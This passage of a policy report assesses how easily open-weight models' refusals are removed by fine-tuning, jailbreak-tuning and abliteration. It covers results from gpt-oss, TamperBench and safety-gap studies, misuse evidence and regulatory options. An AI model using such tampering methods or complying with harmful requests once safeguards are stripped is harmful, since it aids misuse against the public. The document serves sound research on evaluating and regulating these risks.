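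The training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Further methods, such as imitating successful runs by a stronger model or choosing the best of several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts privately on a copy of the target software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

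Removing refusals could not help here, because the original model had never refused the cyber tests. Browsing also helped little. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that a small amount of further training made little difference.

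These results are weaker evidence than the biology results. A test on which every model scores zero can't show whether fine-tuning has brought one of them closer to success. The training set was also small and contained no examples of previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

### The data-filtering result

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved the text it used from several biology-related datasets. To test the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that did about equally well on general tests but was trained without the same reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing. The two then performed about equally at biology, although gpt-oss should have done worse if the reduction had worked.

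The researchers thought this might also be good news, since an attacker may gain little by training the model on more biology. But they list restoring the filtered documents as an untried method that could make the model more capable. The result is weak evidence against strict filtering, because halving a subject's share of the data still leaves the model plenty to learn from. The comparison is less direct than step five requires, since o4-mini is a different model and not an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss.

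OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. The researchers warned that their measurements were noisy, and that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little.

### What the outside reviewers questioned

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table adds up to eight. Among other changes, OpenAI corrected an early version of the protocol test that had overestimated performance and reported refusals separately from failures due to lack of ability.

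METR remained dissatisfied with the threshold. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. This weakens the main argument for release, which is that the model is no more capable than o3. That comparison is reassuring only if o3 is well below the threshold, and METR describes o3 as close to it. In earlier tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all but the protocol test, so the argument depended heavily on that test.

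The review was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what could happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker retrained the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

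OpenAI rejected some of the outside advice it received and explained why in the model card. For instance, reviewers had suggested letting the model choose the best of several attempts in every evaluation, but OpenAI expected little benefit beyond what its partial experiments had shown. Publishing such refusals lets readers judge them, which is more useful than a statement that outsiders reviewed the work.

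### Twenty-one models under nine attacks

The gpt-oss study examined one model in depth, while *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied a standard set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data to imitate accidental damage. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data in different ways, and one left the weights unchanged but altered the model's internal representations while it ran.

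The researchers tried 40 settings for each pairing of a model and an attack. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general academic exam, by no more than a tenth. A separate program rated each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was.

Every model had a worst result above 0.74, including five models with added defences. The most effective attack for 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals). But it averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so an attacker would lose little by choosing a simpler method.

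TAR, the defence discussed in the previous section, lowered the worst result for Llama 3 8B by 0.12. But even before an attack, the protected model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The limit on lost ability made the test more realistic. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, so it was willing to help but probably not very useful. Still, MMLU-Pro is only a general exam, and the harmfulness score doesn't establish that an answer is correct. *TamperBench* is therefore strong evidence about how easily refusals can be removed, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the resulting models are. It also didn't test restrictions based on data filtering.

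### How the gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, combine willingness and knowledge in a single number:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of dangerous biology requests that it agrees to answer. The model's score is accuracy multiplied by compliance. The safety gap is the score after someone removes the safeguards minus the score before. For example, a model with 70% accuracy and 5% compliance has a score of 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the score becomes 0.665, and the gap is 0.63.

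The researchers measured the gap in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models knew more, and removing the safeguards made models of every size much more compliant, so the gap widened with model size. A developer therefore can't test the smallest model in a family and assume the result holds for the largest.

Hossain and colleagues' preliminary tests of larger models also suggest that greater size does not protect refusals from fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

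The safety gap is a convenient summary, but it has flaws. A model that knows nothing and complies with everything would score 0.25 by guessing. The two parts also come from different kinds of question, multiple-choice and open-ended, so multiplying them means assuming that a model that picks the right option could also write a useful answer. An assessor should publish both parts as well as the product. The toolkit includes only two ways of removing safeguards, fine-tuning and suppressing the refusal direction, so it can underestimate what a more inventive attacker would achieve.

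### How a test can give false reassurance

A restriction can pass a test because the test was weak. This happens in several ways:

- Too little training. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 updates and only 2% harmful data, and then tried a stronger one. The table below shows how misleading the first result would have been.
- One source of data. Casper and colleagues note that the contents of the fine-tuning set have a large effect on whether an attack succeeds. An assessor who tries one public dataset has tested that dataset as much as the model.
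- Poor tuning. In the experiments described in the previous section, TAR appeared to hold at the lowest learning rate and failed at the other four.
- No measure of competence. This error can go either way. An attack that wrecks the model may look like a dangerous success, while a reply that opens with a warning and then supplies usable content, as in Hadley's trial, may be counted as a refusal.
- Testing only the intact model. By that method, gpt-oss would have scored zero on the long-form biology questions.

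| Model and defence | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, defence | Strong attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B base model, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

*Harmfulness scores from 0 to 1, from Hossain and colleagues. Booster is another defence that developers apply before release.*

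A developer who ran only the weak attack on Qwen3-8B could truthfully report that its defence had cut harmfulness by almost 90%. That result would be of little use in deciding whether to release the model, because an attacker can train for longer on more harmful data.

### Which developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely used language models, the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten organisations. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, none mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only the gpt-oss report described a tampering test. The researchers knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They note that developers may have done work they did not mention.

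Writing in CTC Sentinel in July 2026, Hadley gives an even lower count, saying he is not aware of any major open-weight release whose developer has published a test of resistance to abliteration. The two claims are compatible if he means abliteration in the strict sense, since OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals by further training. But he defines the test more broadly, as a developer trying to remove its own safeguards and publishing the results. OpenAI did that, so gpt-oss is an exception by his own definition, and he missed it.

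A second exception is Inkling. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dual-use abilities, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses. The reason it gives is that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". The company also reports that outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open-weight models or, in some areas, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than theirs. The second finding is less reassuring, because the safeguards on existing models are easy to remove.

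At least two developers have published the essential part of such a test. These examples don't show that developers generally do so, and Hadley notes that when Moonshot released Kimi K3, nobody outside the company could say how the model would behave with its safeguards removed.

The cost of testing is a poor excuse for the silence, at least for smaller models. Testing nine attacks with 40 settings each would take 360 runs. If each run made 500 updates to an 8-billion-parameter model, at the earlier estimate of under $6 per run, the computing would cost about $2,000 in total. A model with a trillion parameters would cost far more to test, but its developer already has the machines and staff. Hadley thinks a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether a leading open-weight model's safeguards can be removed.

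## Weighing what a removable restriction still prevents

A restriction that people can easily remove may still prevent harm by those who won't make the effort. The best evidence, from cybercrime forums, suggests that small obstacles hold back unskilled users. But that evidence is mostly about hosted models, whose providers can keep repairing their safeguards. Criminals have also avoided open-weight language models because they were worse, and that difference in quality is shrinking. People have already used altered image models to do serious harm.

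### Marginal risk

To judge what a restriction prevents, an assessor has to know what people could do without the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. It proposes six steps for assessing this risk: naming the threat and who would carry it out, describing the risk that exists without open models, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, considering how easily society could defend against the added risk, and stating the assumptions. The paper checks seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and finds six incomplete. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the danger, though they may have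 been right about the danger itself.

Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automatic tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open one. A closed model might not have stopped such an attacker, because its provider can't easily tell whether someone is looking for flaws to exploit or to fix.

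They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but anyone could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could run the result on a laptop or phone.

The first judgement dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models won't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. An assessor would have to recheck that assumption today.

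The same reasoning applies to a single restriction. Roughly,

harm prevented = people deterred × extra harm each would do per month × months until an equivalent is available

where "extra" means beyond what those people would do with their next best tool. Someone who asks for something dangerous out of curiosity, meets a refusal and gives up counts as deterred. A criminal who downloads a stripped copy does not. Nobody can fill in these numbers with any confidence, but the restriction prevents little if any one of them is close to zero.

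The choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. An assessor should therefore compare the risk after a new release with the risk at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the risk just before the release.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the risks with the benefits or account for what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed, and it covers only threats that someone has already identified.

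### Counts, downloads and sales of altered models

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The figures appear in the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News), which draws on research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

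Other counts differ widely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 uncensored models on the site. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, found 3,471 "original" ones. In late September 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, Hadley's organisation, counted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The number of altered models has clearly grown, but the totals depend on whether researchers count all removal methods or only abliteration, and all repositories or only original models.

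Download figures are no easier to interpret. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, the free removal tool described in the section on refusals, told the Financial Times that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times, as The Irish Times reported. His figures work out to about 3,700 downloads for each of some 3,500 models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives a higher average of 15,461, or some 179 million downloads in total. But most altered models probably have few users, because downloads are concentrated in the most popular ones. The tenth most popular model in that paper had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total. Downloads of models in general are even more concentrated. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models made up 80% of downloads.

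A download also doesn't show who ran the model, what they asked or whether they ran it at all. One automated system can download the same file many times, and thousands of people can use a single copy through a website. People can also get models from places other than Hugging Face. Of the applications that 10a Labs examined, 43% had documentation that mentioned Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and only 14% had documentation that mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

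Some people now sell access to models with restrictions removed. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration launched a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, which customers can use through a web browser or API. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* says the company offers it for offensive cyber work, red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) and testing agents. A co-founder said the aim was to let defenders move as fast as possible. The company let customers add their own filters and was working on ways to prevent violence, but it hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks.

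GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 640 gigabytes at two bytes each, so few people could run a copy with its restrictions removed at home. A commercial host removes that obstacle, but it can also identify its customers and close their accounts.

### Documented misuse

The clearest harm involves images. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Counting specialised models gives a better measure of harm for this kind of misuse than for other kinds, because some of these models have hardly any other use.

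The evidence for language models is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user recommended Heretic to someone who wanted AI to make scam calls. Neither example shows that the altered model helped.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley, whose organisation compiled these figures, doesn't say how many cases involved altered models or whether the AI affected the outcome. CBS News reported that the organisation's October 2026 report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used altered models, apart from one extremist chatbot. People have also used ordinary chatbots, with their safeguards in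 place, to plan mass violence.

This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a model that runs on someone's own computer leaves no record with a provider. Hadley also points out that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier.

### Do small obstacles deter anyone?

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for an answer in a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions related to AI between November 2022 and December 2025 and closely read about 3,200 of them. They later examined another sample running to July 2026.

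Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised jailbroken or retrained models for criminals. Forum members were curious and often asked for free access, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with these products. People claiming to have developed one of them admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better. Beginners mostly relied on ready-made scripts and wanted to learn from other people. Experienced programmers used AI for ordinary coding, which no safeguard would have blocked.

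From late 2024, forum members struggled to get around the safeguards of the main hosted models, and a jailbreak usually lasted a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't update a downloaded copy. But those models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and generally gave much worse results. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough expense and trouble to limit large-scale misuse, although they don't stop motivated attackers.

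Their example of altered photographs supports the same conclusion. In 2023 one seller offered to turn a photograph of any woman into a nude image for $1. Customers would have had no reason to pay if they could easily have made the images themselves, though the low price suggests that the obstacle was small. In early 2026 Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, produced such images for ordinary users, prompting an outcry that included calls to ban the platform. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking sellers' prices, since a rise would be a sign that safeguards were working.

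The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about states, professional gangs or people who keep a successful method to themselves. It is also stronger evidence for safeguards on hosted services than for refusals in published weights. Poor quality and the need for hardware put people off open-weight models, and a developer can't count on either to last.

### How far open models lag behind

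If open-weight models trail the best closed ones, defenders get some time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

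The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on the simulated company network described in the section on data filtering, which takes 32 steps to attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading closed model for cyber work even when it was released, so the headline range understates V4-Pro's lag on this test.

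AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably overstated the lag a little. Their lower price may also narrow the practical difference. A long run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeated attempts don't help with a step that the model can never complete.

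Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two other testers, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. Neither task requires the model to complete a long attack, which may explain why these testers found no lag.

AISI doesn't know whether the gap will keep narrowing. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and open-weight models may take longer to match those. In August, Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives defenders much less time than a lag of several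 months.

### When there is little to remove

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and the US CAISI in July 2026 shows why assessors should consider capability separately from safeguards. K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 had not been altered, yet its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. AISI had a similar experience with the earlier open-weight models. When V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers simply asked again.

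Stripping K3's refusals would therefore give an attacker little extra help in these areas. The number of people deterred in the formula above is close to zero. At least for hacking, the case for or against publishing its weights has to rest on what the model can do. Its refusals might hold up better in other subjects, or against someone who openly describes a crime.

The evaluators switched off the closed US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. For an attacker who can't get past the safeguards, K3 may be more useful despite its lower score.

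### Three judgements

Hadley believes that removable guardrails can make the release of a capable open-weight model catastrophically irreversible. His pilot, described in the section on testing, covered 27 models and nearly 2,500 graded answers. Two of the models, which other people had deliberately stripped of their guardrails, complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. About a third of all the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would have returned. In the larger test of more than 130 models in October 2026, every abliterated model failed. Abliteration lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 97 out of 100 to about 3.

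Hadley also answers sceptics who say that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and reliable technology. He argues that a model stripped of its restrictions and run on a private computer is all three, and no provider monitors it. It can encourage a lonely person over many conversations even if no single answer is decisive. Hadley values open weights for privacy, cost and national independence, but he wants developers to try removing their own guardrails before release. If they succeed with a highly capable model, he wants them to consider a controlled release or none.

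His figures are better evidence of whether models comply than of whether harm follows. According to CBS News, the October test checked only whether a model supplied the requested material, not whether anyone could have used it. In the pilot, intact models complied far more often when testers merely claimed to be doing research, which suggests that these models are a fairly easy alternative. A user who is refused can also rephrase the request or try another model. Removing a model's restrictions makes it comply more reliably, but the gain is smaller than a comparison between 100% and zero would suggest.

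Others give more weight to the benefits of open models. Hospitals and banks can process confidential data without sending it to an outside company, and researchers can study a model that its developer can't withdraw or change. Security testers and police sometimes need answers that ordinary models refuse to give. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the decentralisation of power and support for safety research among the benefits. Weidmann told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. Hugging Face says it moderates its site but warns that some of Tech Against Terrorism's proposals could undermine open research, according to Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*.

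Many people on this side also doubt that bans would work. A week after K3's release, a Semafor columnist argued that current Chinese open-weight models can't do much damage, that a ban would be futile and that governments should prepare for more powerful models. The argument is fairly strong for models already in circulation but weaker for unpublished ones, because their developers can still keep the weights private.

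Hughes and colleagues take the third view, that small obstacles are worth keeping even though determined people get past them. They advise policymakers "don't panic", which is compatible with much of what Hadley recommends. Repositories could add to the obstacles by taking down stripped models, but Hugging Face has so far rarely done so. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site removed one model marketed for cyber attacks while thousands of stripped models stayed up.

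### Evidence that would favour each view

A controlled trial could test some of these claims. Researchers would give beginners a difficult but harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. One group would use only a search engine, a second a model trained to refuse that task, and a third the same model with its refusals removed. If the third group did much better than the other two, Hadley's concern would be well founded. If the second group matched the third by rephrasing requests or switching to other models, the refusals would be preventing very little. If many people in the second group gave up, that would suggest that even small obstacles can stop beginners.

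Criminal investigations could also support Hadley if they showed that a stripped model supplied something the attacker couldn't have obtained elsewhere. Describing such a case in advance helps. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack might happen.

The case for openness would be stronger if there were records of defenders using models with their restrictions removed to find and fix flaws faster than they could have with vetted access to a closed model, and weaker if such access served most defenders just as well.

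Forum data could show whether obstacles that take little effort to overcome still deter people as open-weight models improve. If beginners keep ignoring models with their restrictions removed, even when those models are nearly as good as the best hosted ones, the small effort involved is probably deterring them, or they have little use for AI in the first place. If many switch to those models and start reporting successes, the poor quality of earlier models was holding them back.

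## Writing a rule for models permitted only in restricted form

The main AI laws and official guidelines in the European Union, the United States and China do not specify how much modification a restriction must withstand. A rule that permits a model only in restricted form needs to specify this amount if the developer plans to publish the weights. Otherwise, the rule controls only the version the developer releases, which other people can modify within hours.

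The most promising approach is to judge a model by what it becomes after someone spends a stated sum trying to convert it, and to place duties on companies that distribute or run altered copies. The table compares these two parts with three alternatives.

| Rule | Who enforces it | Who bears most of the cost | What cheap fine-tuning does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the model as released | A regulator, using tests of one version | People harmed by altered versions | Defeats it |
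| Judge it after a stated amount of modification | A regulator with skilled testers | Developers | Defeats it if the test was too weak |
| Permit only hosted or staged access | The host, under supervision | Users who need their own copy | Little, while the weights stay private |
| Place duties on modifiers, repositories and hosts | A regulator, mainly through large companies | Those companies and legitimate modifiers | Lets small modifiers escape |
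| Leave models free and protect the targets | Police, software makers and other defenders | Defenders | Adds to the number of capable attackers |

### Judging the model as released

Under the simplest rule, a regulator tests the version the developer publishes and holds the developer responsible only for that version. The argument for this rule is that developers can find out before release whether they have complied, and that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what strangers do afterwards. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar argument against a California bill in 2024, saying that developers can't predict every use of their models.

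The rule works fairly well for hosted models, because people use the version the regulator tested, but badly for open-weight models. A regulator who applied it to gpt-oss would have recorded the released version's score of zero on questions about biological threats and missed what the model could do after fine-tuning.

According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), China's draft export controls of October 2026 would require a Chinese company to get a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export. The draft lists AI agent technology separately. A model that meets none of these criteria could therefore be exported without a licence even if its new owner could cheaply train it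 to act as an agent.

The government took comments on the draft until November 15, and companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. The effect on open-weight models may be small. Akin reports that the controls exempt technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release, and that open-sourced technology may qualify for automatic authorisation.

The US executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also concerns models before release. It directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide, with the help of a classified test of cyber skills, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention fine-tuning or open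 weights, and it states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework in August without releasing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

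Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported that officials told American companies on August 4 that the US tests would not apply to open-weight models from their Chinese rivals. The Straits Times republished the report as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This was a setback for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. If the report is right, the framework leaves out some of the models whose restrictions are easiest to remove.

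### Judging the model after modification

A regulator could instead require testers to try to remove the restriction, using a fixed budget and the procedure described in the section on testing, and then judge the resulting model. This measures what the public will face once the weights are released. It also treats developers consistently, because a model passes only if it can't do anything very dangerous after the attempt. A model that never had dangerous capabilities can therefore pass even if its refusals are removed in minutes.

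The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step for open-weight releases. It considers audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing the risks of these releases. Toh and Jain would ask whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning before deciding who may have access to it. If someone had shown that the safeguards could be removed, the model would get the narrowest access its category allows or move provisionally to a stricter category. Aguirre and Tech Against Terrorism also want regulators or developers to plan for the removal of guardrails.

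Of the texts now in use, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to this rule. Following the code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls on signatories whose models pose systemic risk to adopt safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how they release the model. It doesn't specify how much fine-tuning to test against or what result counts as a pass, so a developer could test with 64 updates, a regulator might expect 10,000, and both could claim to be following the code.

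Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, a developer may argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category, but it can't rely on safeguards such as trained refusals to make that argument. It has to show that the model lacks capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and the evidence may include how it selected the training data. A missing ability can therefore help the developer's case in principle. But the comparison concerns advanced capabilities in general, so filtering out one hazardous subject would probably not exempt an otherwise leading model.

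California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers legally responsible for cheap modifications of their models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. This duty included copies fine-tuned by others, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

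Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He later signed a successor bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but it does not require a restriction to pass any test after others modify the model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft guide to managing misuse, NIST AI 800-1, covers the risks of releasing weights, but it is voluntary.

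Opponents of the second rule can fairly object that it would probably amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models when their dangerous abilities are still in the weights, since no known method makes refusals durable. Whether a ban is justified depends on how much harm the release would add, which the test can't determine. The test can only stop a developer from using a weak restriction as a reason to publish.

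Cheap fine-tuning can still defeat this rule if the testing budget is smaller than a real attacker's, or if testers use a fixed list of methods that developers learn to defend against. Testing also requires people who can carry out the attacks well, and a regulator, unlike the developer, may lack the computers and staff to test the largest models.

### Hosted and staged access

A stricter rule would keep the weights of some models private and permit access only through a host. Toh and Jain propose this for the most capable systems. Organisations would use these systems under agreements that require identification and records of use, and that allow the host to withdraw access. Toh and Jain would leave small models for education fully open and have independent evaluation bodies define the categories.

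For a model that is dangerous without its restriction, requiring hosting is the only one of the five rules that keeps the restriction under someone's control after release. Cheap fine-tuning doesn't defeat hosting unless someone steals the weights, but the rule must also cover fine-tuning services, because customers can use them to remove refusals.

The restriction burdens people with good reasons to want their own copy, such as hospitals, researchers and developers working in languages that large companies neglect. Users also become dependent on the host and on any government that can give it orders, because the power to switch off a dangerous model can also deprive legitimate users of a service they need. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models in 2026 under an export-control order.

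Staged access, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3, is a compromise that gives testers time to attack the restriction while the developer can still change its mind. But it offers no protection after the last stage, so a rule that requires stages should also specify what result would stop the developer from moving to the next stage.

China's draft would favour hosting, because a foreign customer could use a restricted Chinese model through an API or app without an export licence, while deploying the model on computers abroad would count as an export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the controls on leading models mainly as protection for intellectual property. The commerce ministry has also given misuse as a reason. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a spokesperson warns that non-state actors could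 attack critical infrastructure.

### Duties on modifiers, repositories and hosts

A government could also regulate the people who alter models and the companies that store or run the results. Tech Against Terrorism supports such duties for repositories and for inference providers, which run models for customers. The best argument for these duties is that they can still work after the weights are public. The people who alter models are numerous and often anonymous, but a few large companies handle much of the traffic in altered models.

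EU law puts some duties on a very small number of modifiers. The AI Act gives most responsibilities for a model to its "provider", usually the developer. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the European Commission considers that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this is the case when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training.

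The threshold for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 500,000 times the 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations in the first section's fine-tuning example. The accelerator assumed in that example would take about 166 years to reach the threshold, which would cost about $14.6 million at $10 an hour. Shen and colleagues trained a capable coding agent in 40 accelerator-days, which would be about 1/1,500 of the threshold.

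The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is deliberately high so that most fine-tuning falls outside it and developers can build on existing models without excessive burdens. This makes sense for a company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products. But the amount of computing used doesn't show how dangerous a change is, so someone who strips a model's refusals in 45 minutes is treated the same as that company.

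The gap is even larger in the Llama example. The AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk only if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this model's training took fewer. Unless the Commission designates the model individually, the Act's systemic-risk rules don't require Meta or the modifier to manage what the altered version can do. Other laws, including criminal law, still apply to people who use it.

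If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original training took and can't estimate it, Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For the Llama model, the second figure is 63 times lower than the ordinary threshold, so a modifier would have a strong incentive to estimate the original computing. The lower figure is still about 24 times what Shen and colleagues used.

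A modifier who crosses the threshold usually must document only the modification. But if the model has systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the threshold never applies to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that released a model as a tool and later trained it as an agent would therefore remain responsible for both versions.

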